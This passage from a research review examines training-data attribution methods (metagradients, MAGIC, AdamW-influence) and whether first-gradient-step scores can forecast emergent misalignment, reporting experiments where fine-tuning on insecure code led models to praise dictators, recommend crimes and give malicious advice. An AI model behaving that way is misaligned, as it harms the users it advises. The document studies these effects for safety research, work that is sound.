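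Adam is one source of trouble because it divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. When this average is close to zero, a tiny change in a gradient can greatly change the step. If the average is 10⁻¹², for example, Adam normally multiplies the step by up to a million. For Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom added 10⁻⁶ to the average before taking the square root, which limits the multiplier to 1,000.

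This changes the optimizer, so the metagradient describes a run with the modified Adam. A developer who has already trained a model with standard Adam would have to retrain it with the modified one to get the same smoothness. Finding a smooth version of a training procedure can take work, and even with a modified optimizer, metagradients can become unreliable over long runs.

For models trained from scratch, a simpler fix is to start differentiating after the first few hundred training steps. The metagradient then can't account for the data in those first steps. Fine-tuning already starts from a trained model, so it may need less adjustment, although Ilyas and Engstrom used the modified Adam for both language models they fine-tuned.

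### Many outputs at a lower cost

Each metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and MAGIC needs a separate one for each output. For a single test image on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one GPU and was 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK and EK-FAC. But TRAK and EK-FAC need hardly any more compute for additional outputs, while MAGIC would need the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,500 training runs for 500 outputs.

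Chen and colleagues reduce this computation. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several outputs' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their metagradients. A developer who needs only the metagradient of the average safety margin over 500 prompts can therefore compute it exactly with one backward pass.

Computing a separate metagradient for each prompt takes more work. The researchers use a method they call sketching. They run a limited number of backward passes, each for a different mix of outputs, and approximate each output's metagradient as a combination of the resulting metagradients. To find the best combination for each output, they add one forward pass through the training run for every backward pass.

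The choice of mixes depends on what the developer wants to know. One algorithm, MAGE, is designed to reproduce the full table of effects as closely as possible. Outputs with large effects dominate this table, so MAGE concentrates on them. The other algorithm, SPELL, gives each output equal importance, which suits predictions about individual prompts. For 500 outputs of the CIFAR-10 network and 100 backward passes, MAGE had a relative error of 0.16 on the table and an LDS of 0.34. SPELL had a much larger error, 0.78, but a higher LDS, 0.45.

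The next table compares SPELL with exact metagradients, again for 500 outputs. The last row shows a baseline that uses its backward passes on 50 individual outputs and estimates the rest from those. All scores are measured against 300 retrained models.

| Method | Backward passes | Language model, 1% removed | Language model, 5% removed | Image network, 1% removed | Image network, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
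| Exact metagradients | 500 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 50 individual outputs | 50 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

SPELL makes better use of a small budget than the baseline, but it loses a lot of accuracy. Cutting the number of backward passes by 80% lowers the LDS for the language model from 0.995 to 0.55. A developer who needs accurate predictions may do better to choose a few important outputs or averages and calculate their metagradients exactly.

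### Starting from the finished run

Like the forecasts from the pretrained model, MAGIC is a first-order method, but it is linear in the weights on the training examples rather than in the network's parameters. It can therefore account for large changes in the parameters and features during the run.

With plain SGD, the one-step forecast and MAGIC use the same derivative, taken at different example weights. MAGIC takes it at the finished run, where every training example has a weight of 1, and the one-step forecast takes it where every example has a weight of 0. When all the example weights are 0, the model never moves, so every gradient in the product formula comes from the pretrained model and every factor in Jₖ is 1. The metagradient is then the one-step gradient product, summed over each example's appearances in the run.

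In the two-weight network, the output h = (u − 1)(v − 1) is a side effect that the starting gradients miss completely. If training stops at time 0.5, h reaches 0.425. Because there is only one training example, reducing its weight to 0.9 has the same effect as stopping at time 0.45. The table compares h with the two first-order predictions for several values of this weight.

| Weight on the example | Actual h | Predicted from the pretrained weights | Predicted from the finished run |
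|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0 | 0.425 (measured) |
| 0.9 | 0.392 | 0 | 0.396 |
| 0.5 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.279 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.132 |

The metagradient predicts the effect of a 10% reduction well. It correctly attributes the side effect to the training example, even though the gradient of h was zero at the start. But it is wrong about removing the example altogether, because it predicts that 0.132 of the side effect would remain when none would. The forecast from the pretrained weights, by contrast, is right only where there has been no training.

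MAGIC also doesn't have to predict that h reaches 0.425, because it measures h after training. Its high correlations are therefore for predicting how a known result would change if the training data were slightly different. A developer who has not yet fine-tuned the model has neither that result nor the intermediate states that the backward pass needs.

A developer who wants to know whether a trained model would be safe without one particular set of documents can retrain it once without them. This takes less computation than a metagradient and involves no linear approximation. A metagradient becomes worthwhile when there are many possible edits to compare, because a single backward pass gives a prediction for every subset of the data. The developer can then retrain with the most promising edit and check the result.

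## How long a run can trajectory methods follow?

Trajectory methods trace a training example's effect through the later steps of a recorded run. They can follow some complete fine-tuning runs closely, but their accuracy depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps. In one set of small models trained from scratch, this accuracy was gone within 400 steps. Even an accurate score for a single example's effect may apply only to the run that produced it.

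### Removing one example from one step

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared trajectory scores with a very narrow ground truth. They take a finished run, leave one example out of the update at one step, and repeat the rest of the run with the same batches in the same order. The true effect is the change in loss on a test example:

effect of z at step t = loss(final weights without z at step t) − loss(original final weights)

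If z comes up again in a later epoch, the model still trains on it, so the effect is not the same as deleting z from the dataset.

They sort the errors in trajectory scores into three classes:

- Configuration error occurs when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one, such as the wrong optimizer or learning-rate schedule.
- Algorithm error comes from approximations in the calculation, mainly the first-order expansion.
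- System error comes from rounding and from GPU operations that don't give identical results each time. It affects retraining too, and they found it to be small.

A record of the run is enough to get the batches and learning rates right. Correcting for the optimizer is harder.

### Why SGD formulas misdescribe AdamW

Most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. SGD-influence, which multiplies an early effect by one factor for each later step, assumes that every update is proportional to the current gradient. AdamW's updates depart from this assumption in two ways.

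Removing an example from one AdamW step changes later steps too, because AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients. With the usual β1 of 0.9, a gradient contributes 10% of its value to the average at first, 9% at the next step and 8.1% at the one after. AdamW also rescales its updates, so they aren't linear in the gradient. If leaving out an example halves a weight's gradient, the first SGD step halves, but the first AdamW step stays about the same.

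Deng and colleagues' corrected method, AdamW-influence, removes the example from the gradient and then tracks how the weights and both running averages respond. It takes about three times as much computation and working memory as SGD-influence. The table shows rank correlations with the true effects for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Steps | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
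|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia text | 48 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia text | 48 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions | 64 | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions | 64 | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Small digit classifier | 78 | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Small digit classifier | 78 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

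The influence formula has to match the optimizer. When the researchers trained the digit classifier with SGD at a learning rate of 0.0001, SGD-influence reached 0.94 and AdamW-influence only 0.45.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, found the same problem with a different measure. They used repeated retraining to estimate the Shapley values of the same training examples under SGD and under Adam, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Sampling noise may explain part of this disagreement, but the mismatch also appeared within a single Adam run. In that run, the correlation with the real effects of single steps was 0.84 for SGD-based scores and above 0.99 for Adam-based scores.

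### Learning rate and remaining steps

With the right optimizer, most of the remaining error for the digit classifier came from treating each update as linear. Each step adds a small error that grows with the learning rate, and later steps carry it forward. Scores are therefore least reliable for examples the model saw early in a long run with a high learning rate. Near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

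In GPT-2, the effect of adding training steps depended on the learning rate. When Deng and colleagues doubled the training data, which raised the number of steps from 48 to 96, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 0.00001.

The Llama result is discouraging because even its highest learning rate was low. The 64-step run never reached that stated rate, because it ended during the 100-step warm-up, while the rate was still rising from near zero. In a separate data-selection experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned the same model at 0.00004, almost seven times the highest rate stated for the 64-step run.

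However, these scores contain other approximations. For both language models, AdamW-influence tracked only small random samples of the weights. It also replaced the Hessian with a matrix built from products of gradients. Like the Gauss-Newton matrix in SOURCE, this matrix has no negative curvature. The error from this replacement also grows with the learning rate, so the results don't show that an exact derivative would fail at the same point.

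Deng and colleagues also derive a proxy that estimates the error without retraining. Let s be the predicted shift in the model's weights at step t after removing an example. The new error at that step in weight i is roughly proportional to

η · (‖s‖² / √vᵢ + (Hs)ᵢ² / vᵢ)

where η is the learning rate, vᵢ is Adam's average squared gradient for that weight and H is the Hessian. The term with ‖s‖² comes from changes in the loss's curvature and would arise with any optimizer. The other comes from Adam's rescaling. Both depend on the square of the shift, so doubling the shift quadruples the error and doubles it relative to the predicted effect.

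The proxy is the sum of these errors over the run. In four tests on small digit classifiers, each with 4,992 training examples, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. It can identify examples whose scores are less reliable. But it measures error in the final weights, not in any particular output, and computing it requires a recorded run.

The same trade-off applies when developers use trajectory scores to choose data during training. At each step, Deng and colleagues' method scores each candidate in a batch by how much training on it now should reduce the validation loss K steps later, then trains on the best ones. A small K misses delayed effects, and a large K lets error build up. For the digit classifier, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. The largest K they tried was 25, so the best K at the lowest rate may be higher.

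The lookahead for Llama 3.2-1B was only two steps. With half of the candidates kept, it gave a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.89, compared with 1.96 for scoring the data through a complete earlier run and 2.03 for SGD-based scores computed during training.

### Overflow in a long run

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC's exact metagradients on a much longer run. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test set had 200 problems of the second kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3.

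The 86-million-parameter model trained for 30,518 steps. As the backward pass went through these steps, the running metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, even the lower rate multiplies it by

1.004^30,518 ≈ 10^53

The standard 32-bit format can hold numbers up to about 3 × 10^38. A metagradient that starts at 1 would pass this limit after about 22,000 steps. In the actual run, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

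A number format with a wider range could store the result, but the prediction still wouldn't be useful, because removing data never changes the loss by a factor like 10^53. The derivative might be correct for an extremely small change in an example's weight, but it wouldn't predict the effect of leaving the example out.

Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the running metagradient at each step, which left the trained model unchanged. This stopped the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. Each test used 12 retrained models, so a correlation would need to be about 0.59 or higher to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The scores may have had some predictive value, but the tests gave no evidence of it. Limiting the metagradient also changes the derivative, so this was no longer a test of the exact method.

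Stronger damping (a larger constant inside the square root in Adam's update) did not fix the problem. At the damping levels tried in full runs, the trained model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 189 after ordinary training.

### Windows of 100 steps

Metagradients worked much better over short windows. Lee and colleagues continued training the 152-million-parameter model for 100 steps from each of four saved checkpoints, and calculated scores only for those steps. For each window, they then retrained the model from the checkpoint 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the window's data. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the other, which began when the model could solve 17 of the 200 test problems and was just starting to learn the skill.

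A plain gradient product, calculated at the checkpoint where each window began, had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21 across six windows, while MAGIC reached 0.57 to 0.99 on the same retrained models. By the gradient product's scores, arithmetic looked helpful and web text harmful. That ranking seems sensible, but the scores did not agree with retraining, so a plausible ranking is weak evidence that a one-step forecast works.

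Forecasts over longer windows were less accurate in the smaller model. With 256 sequences per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. With 128 sequences per step, it still reached 0.85 over 100 steps, but with 64 it fell to 0.08. Lee and colleagues warn that batch size and the number of steps varied together across their tests, so they can't separate the two effects.

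### Why fine-tuning may be easier to follow

The same software gave very different results on a complete fine-tuning run. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and checked the scores against 400 retrained models. MAGIC's LDS was 0.98, compared with 0.39 for SOURCE and 0.26 for influence functions with EK-FAC.

They also used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens, or about 1,000 steps. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC rated most influential for answering biosecurity questions raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%. MAGIC clearly identified influential data, but this test doesn't measure whether it predicted the size of the effect correctly. The test is also easier than ranking random subsets.

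Fine-tuning runs are usually shorter than pretraining runs and have lower learning rates, which makes them easier for trajectory methods to follow. Starting from pretrained weights may help too. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks that were identical except for a small change to one copy's weights, using the same batches in the same order. They then checked whether the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of final weights, which would indicate that the copies had settled into different solutions.

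In an image network trained from random weights, changing one weight at the start was enough to cause this. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. In the image networks, Adam reduced stability, while larger batches and a longer warm-up increased it.

Longer pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. The versions of BERT with the longest pretraining were the least stable on two of five language tasks, and longer pretraining could also make the language model OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Starting from a heavily trained model therefore does not guarantee that a fine-tuning run will be easy for trajectory methods to follow.

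Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between their paired image networks did not grow exponentially. If real differences between runs level off while the metagradient keeps growing, the metagradient must eventually overstate the effect of any removal large enough to matter.

### Do scores transfer to another run?

A score that is accurate for one run can be useless for another. Lee and colleagues scored the same 512-token blocks of training data in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlations between windows ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Between random seeds, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.08, and the most extreme 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

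The order of training examples is one possible reason. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the same example can have different effects at different points in training. The paper also notes that if a model helps generate its own training data, removing an example changes the later data. Trajectory methods normally assume that the later data stays the same.

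Fine-tuning removes one source of variation because every run can start from the same pretrained weights. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that random starting weights caused more variation in the effects of single examples than batch order did. When only batch order varied, these effects were mostly consistent for a small image network trained on 150 digits, but not for a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA on the same digits. Better scoring methods can reduce the variation somewhat. Across three seeds, scores from *f-INE* (2025) varied 64% less, relative to their average size, than those from LESS, an established gradient-based method.

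A forecast for any run on a dataset has to predict what such runs have in common. Averaging scores over seeds, as Ilyas and Engstrom suggest, may take many runs. The highest agreement between seeds in the arithmetic experiments was 0.08. If that agreement comes from a component shared by all runs, the average over about 50 runs would correlate at 0.9 with that component. If the true agreement is zero, averaging would not work with any number of runs.

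The average over runs may also hide a rare unsafe outcome. Suppose fine-tuning on a dataset leaves a safety margin of 2 in nine runs out of ten and −8 in the tenth. The average is 1, which looks safe, but a tenth of the models are unsafe. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore aim to predict how the whole distribution of outputs depends on the data. They show that some training examples can change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean.

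Patterns across kinds of data are more reproducible. The arithmetic data in *MathaMAGICal* came in four families: worked examples, single calculations, descriptions in words and traces of computer code. Worked examples and single calculations were the most overrepresented among the extreme scores, and this held across seeds and training settings. They were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so the scores showed which kinds of data affected the skill most, but not whether a family helped overall.

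To measure each family's effect, Lee and colleagues removed one family at a time and continued training for eight epochs, with three seeds each. After removing a random set of blocks of the same size, the models solved an average of 148 of the 200 test problems. They solved none without worked examples, 126 without single calculations, 139 without code traces, and 144 without descriptions in words. This order matched how often each family appeared among the extreme scores, but with only four families, a perfect match would occur by chance 1 time in 24. Worked examples also had the same format as the test, which probably explains part of their effect.

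The effects of whole datasets can carry over to models of another size. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models on ten data mixtures. Across these mixtures, the test losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. The correlation was weaker on two question-answering datasets. These models were also trained from scratch, but when Jin and Ren repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo-7B with a different seed, a whole task caused largely the same pattern of forgetting. A forecast for any run is therefore more likely to succeed if it compares datasets or broad kinds of data than if it ranks single examples.

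## Can the first gradient step foresee broad misalignment?

The first gradient step contains a little information about broad misalignment, but not enough to separate dangerous datasets from harmless ones. In the most direct test so far, a gradient score computed before fine-tuning predicted fairly well which prompts would shift towards misaligned answers. The score was also slightly higher for a dataset of insecure code than for a harmless version of the same data. But ordinary chat data scored higher than both, and after training, models trained on the harmless version gave misaligned answers more often than those trained on the insecure code.

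### The insecure-code experiments

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model praised dictators, recommended crimes and gave malicious advice in reply to questions unrelated to code.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that broad misalignment did not result from training on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, such as a security course. The educational dataset is a demanding test for a forecast because its code is nearly identical to the harmful dataset's, so the forecast has to reflect the difference in the request.

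To measure misalignment, Betley and colleagues had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. On the same eight questions, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time and the secure-code model 0.2%. The effect varied widely between questions. The average alignment score was 32 points lower for the insecure-code model on a question about its wishes, but only 2 points lower on one from a user fed up with their husband. A forecast of the misalignment rate therefore depends heavily on which questions it covers.

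### Scoring the first step

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf applies the one-step gradient product to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Because Adam's first step uses only the signs of the gradient, the score for a dataset D and a prompt i is

score = ∇Mᵢ(w₀) · [−sign(∇L_D(w₀))]

Here L_D is the loss on 64 examples from the dataset, and Mᵢ is the margin of a misaligned answer to the prompt over an aligned one.

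Nadaf built 195 such pairs, covering 75 prompts. Both answers in each pair came from the same pool, sampled from three models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, the margin might have measured a change in writing style. Nadaf also roughly matched the answers' lengths, because each log-probability is a sum over every token in the answer.

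Insecure code scored higher than its educational counterpart on 69% of the prompts. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was only about 7% of the typical score.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on each dataset with three random seeds and measured the margins again at six checkpoints. The table shows three of these checkpoints. Each correlation is between the first-step score and the actual change in margin, computed across prompts. The changes are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm.

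| Training step | Insecure code: correlation | Insecure code: average rise | Educational: correlation | Educational: average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 37.4 | 0.77 | 34.5 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 38.7 | 0.78 | 34.8 |
| 375 | 0.79 | 39.5 | 0.78 | 35.0 |

Almost all the movement happened in the first 20 steps, and the score predicted the final margins about as well as the early ones, as a linear view of fine-tuning would predict. If the links between the data and these prompts had formed midway through training, the score should have correlated weakly with the early margins and strongly with the later ones. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.62 to 0.67, so prompts with unusually large changes account for some of the agreement.

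The score doesn't predict the size of the change. For insecure code, it averaged about 17.8 million nats per unit of step size. At the run's peak learning rate of 0.00001, that implies a rise of 178 nats from a single step, more than four times what the whole run produced. One reason may be that Nadaf calculated the step over roughly 10 billion weights but trained with LoRA, whose first Adam step uses the signs of a gradient with far fewer entries.

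Another result suggests that the score measures something relevant to misalignment. Inoculation frames the training prompts so that the bad behaviour is unsurprising. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, earlier work used it to cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%. In Nadaf's test, it lowered the first-step score by 1.48 million compared with scrambled text of the same length, slightly more than the 1.30 million gap between insecure and educational code. But Nadaf did not train models with this framing, so the forecast is untested.

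### Benign chat scores higher

The results look much weaker when the comparison includes other kinds of data. The next table shows the average cosine similarity between each direction in weight space and the gradient of the margin. The cosines are all small because the space has many dimensions.

| Direction | Average cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.000003 |
| Total weight change in the three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
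| First step on educational insecure code | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on benign chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code, with answers no longer matched to prompts | 0.0317 |
| First step on the misaligned answers themselves | 0.0734 |

Every kind of real text pushed the model towards the misaligned answers, and benign chat did so more than insecure code, by a statistically significant margin. A developer who used the score to screen datasets would therefore flag benign chat before insecure code. Nadaf could not explain why all text has this effect.

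The correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 also overstate how well the forecasts capture the effect of a particular dataset, because they mostly reflect how easily training changes the margin on each prompt. Suppose that training on any text raises the margin by 60 nats on one prompt and 20 on another, and that insecure code adds 2 to each. A forecast based only on the 60 and the 20 would rank the prompts perfectly while containing no information about the dataset. Nadaf's data are consistent with this explanation, since the scores for the two code datasets had a correlation of 0.99 across prompts, and each dataset's scores predicted the other's results nearly as well as its own. Most of the accuracy of Jin and Ren's forecasts of forgetting likewise came from how easily each example was forgotten.

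The difference between the datasets was also inconsistent across topics. In the test's largest category, which had 13 prompts from vulnerable users, insecure code scored higher than educational code on only five.

The score did not predict how the models behaved. Nadaf collected 400 free-form responses from each fine-tuned model to the eight questions from the original study. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers. The models trained on insecure code gave them 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code 4.5% to 8.0%. The educational models gave more misaligned answers with every seed at both checkpoints tested, although the uncertainty on each rate was large. This is the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o, and of what the first-step scores suggested.

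### How a margin forecast can miss behaviour

A margin can rise a long way without changing a model's answers. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf's margins averaged about −79 nats. An average rise of 39.5 nats brings them to about −40, where the aligned answer is still more than 10¹⁷ times as likely as the misaligned one. Behaviour depends on whether the margins for some prompts rise above zero, which is hard to tell from the average.

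A positive margin doesn't mean that a model will misbehave, because the margin compares only two of the many answers the model could give. On some pairs, the misaligned answer was already more likely before fine-tuning, in one case by 133 nats. Both answers in such a pair may be so unlikely that the model would practically never write either.

Training can also make particular texts more likely for reasons unrelated to their content. In another experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned one copy of the model on bad data from four fields and another on benign data of the same amount and variety. The bad data raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128 nats, and the benign data raised it by 115. But the model trained on bad data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the model trained on benign data. Someone who predicted both increases to within 10% could still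 have confused the two models.

The behavioural measurements also have problems. The judge gave a strongly misaligned model's answers only ten different alignment scores, and more than four-fifths of the answers received a 20 or a 30. The cutoff for misalignment lies between these two values, so a slight change in how the judge rounds could change the misalignment rate considerably. Three of the eight questions never produced a misaligned answer from any of the code-trained models, and one question dominated the results. The reversed ranking of insecure and educational code may therefore be partly an artifact of the questions and the judge, but the results still provide no evidence that the score can predict behaviour.

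Margins and behaviour sometimes change together. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, which gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts outside their fields. All three models' margins also shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of ten held-out pairs. The average shifts were almost identical (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290), but the financial model gave misaligned answers noticeably more often than the others. The margins therefore showed that the models had become misaligned but gave little indication of how much.

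### How curvature can turn a safe first step into a harmful run

Nadaf's score at least detects a push towards the misaligned answers. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider a worse case, in which the first step looks completely safe but training still damages safety.

They assume that safety depends mainly on a few sensitive directions in weight space. A random update would barely move the weights along these directions. If 100 directions out of a billion are sensitive, on average only a ten-millionth of the update's squared length lies along them. But real updates are not random, and their direction changes during training.

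Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Under gradient flow, the weights start moving at the rate −g. As they move, the gradient itself changes, which gives them an acceleration of Hg. After a short time t,

w(t) − w₀ = −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg + O(t³)

If g has no component along the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. The second term can still move the weights along those directions, and a forecast that uses only g will not account for this movement.

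Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. Its fine-tuning loss is −a − ab, and its safety depends only on b. The starting gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step raises a and leaves b unchanged. But once a is positive, raising b also lowers the loss. b reaches 0.005 by time 0.1 and 0.54 by time 1. The forecast missed the side effect h in the earlier two-weight network for a similar reason, because h's own starting gradient was zero.

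Springer and colleagues set three conditions for this kind of failure:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** a few directions account for nearly all of the model's sensitivity on safe responses. They measure this with the Fisher matrix F, which describes how quickly the model's predicted probabilities change as the weights move.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the component of g along those directions has a length of at most ε, a small number.
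- **Curvature coupling:** the component of Hg along them, weighted by the square root of F, has a length of at least γ.

They then prove that the weighted movement along the sensitive directions is at least

(γ/2)·t² − c·ε·t − O(t³)

where c depends on the largest eigenvalue of F. They also assume that the starting model is already optimal on the safe responses, though they show that a weaker condition is enough. At an optimum, the loss in safety has no first-order term and is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ for a weight change Δ. Since Δ grows as t² along the sensitive directions, they conclude that the harm grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the harm by 16.

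The proof of this last conclusion has a gap. The quadratic formula for harm has an error proportional to the cube of the total distance moved, and that distance grows in proportion to t. The error can therefore be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. This error doesn't arise in the example with a and b because safety depends only on b. In a real network, the t⁴ law would need a further assumption about how movement in the other directions affects safety.

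The claim that harm is inevitable also depends on the curvature coupling being large enough. Springer and colleagues did not measure this coupling because doing so required too much computation, but they did use 100 safe responses to confirm that a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had a judge rate the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

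| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning Qwen on mathematics did nearly as much damage as fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, so the apparent content of a dataset can be a poor predictor of its effect. But fine-tuning Llama with LoRA on either mathematics or dialogue summaries did not make it more harmful.

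When all the weights were trained, the overlap between a model's weight change and the sensitive directions mostly separated the harmful datasets from the benign ones. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. Because this overlap uses the weights after fine-tuning, it can't serve as a forecast. It also doesn't show whether the weights moved toward the sensitive directions from the first step or reached them through curvature.

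Nadaf's measurements fit parts of this theory. The total weight changes in the three misaligned models had five to seven times less overlap with the starting margin gradient than a first step on insecure code did, so the direction that matters at the start evidently doesn't dominate by the end. However, those models were trained on advice rather than code, and a small cosine can still produce a large change if the weights move far enough. The theory also can't explain why the first step on insecure code already pushes towards misaligned answers, since it assumes the first step has almost no effect on safety.

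### When misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment often develops later than skill at the fine-tuning task, which makes a first-step forecast less useful than it would be if the two developed together. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code, usually with two random seeds. At each checkpoint, they had the models complete 240 sentences on topics such as deception and power, and a judge rated the completions. They counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

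Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. For each of these seven runs, the table shows the last checkpoint at which the difference was not significant and how much of the insecure-code task the model had learned by then. Each run lasted about 40 steps.

| Model | Last step without significant misalignment | Task learned |
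|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by these checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore see emergent misalignment as a result of overtraining that developers can often avoid by stopping early. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints weren't available, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

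The gap in timing may be smaller than it appears in the table, because misalignment could have been growing before the difference became statistically significant. If harm grew as t⁴, only a sixteenth of the final amount would be present halfway through a run. A slower, steadier rise could also look like a sudden onset once it became large enough to detect.

Whether models become misaligned before they learn the task also depends on the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned after learning only 39% of the task on average. Stopping early never prevented this without giving up more than a tenth of the task performance. Some models also became less truthful almost immediately when trained on insecure code. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B did so before it had measurably learned the task.

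In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about separating the task from its side effects. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset but found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The two results may be compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured the ability to write insecure code, which can level off while the training loss keeps falling.

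Longer training can also undo protection against misalignment. During fine-tuning, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricts internal features linked to misalignment. This worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned as training continued. A forecast that is accurate for the first epoch could therefore be wrong for later ones.

### Can early forecasts and late misalignment both be right?

Nadaf's margins had nearly stopped changing by step 20, after 320 examples. The earliest onset of misbehaviour in Schreiber and Goldstein's table came after step 8, or 1,024 examples. The comparison is rough because the learning rates and models differ, but it suggests that the early rise in the margin and the later misbehaviour are separate changes.

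The early rise in Nadaf's average margin was probably mostly a general response to fine-tuning. The educational runs had almost the same rise, and benign chat scored even higher at the first step. A behaviour can appear late if a slowly rising margin eventually crosses a threshold, but that doesn't explain the delay here, because the average margin rose by only about 2 nats after step 20.

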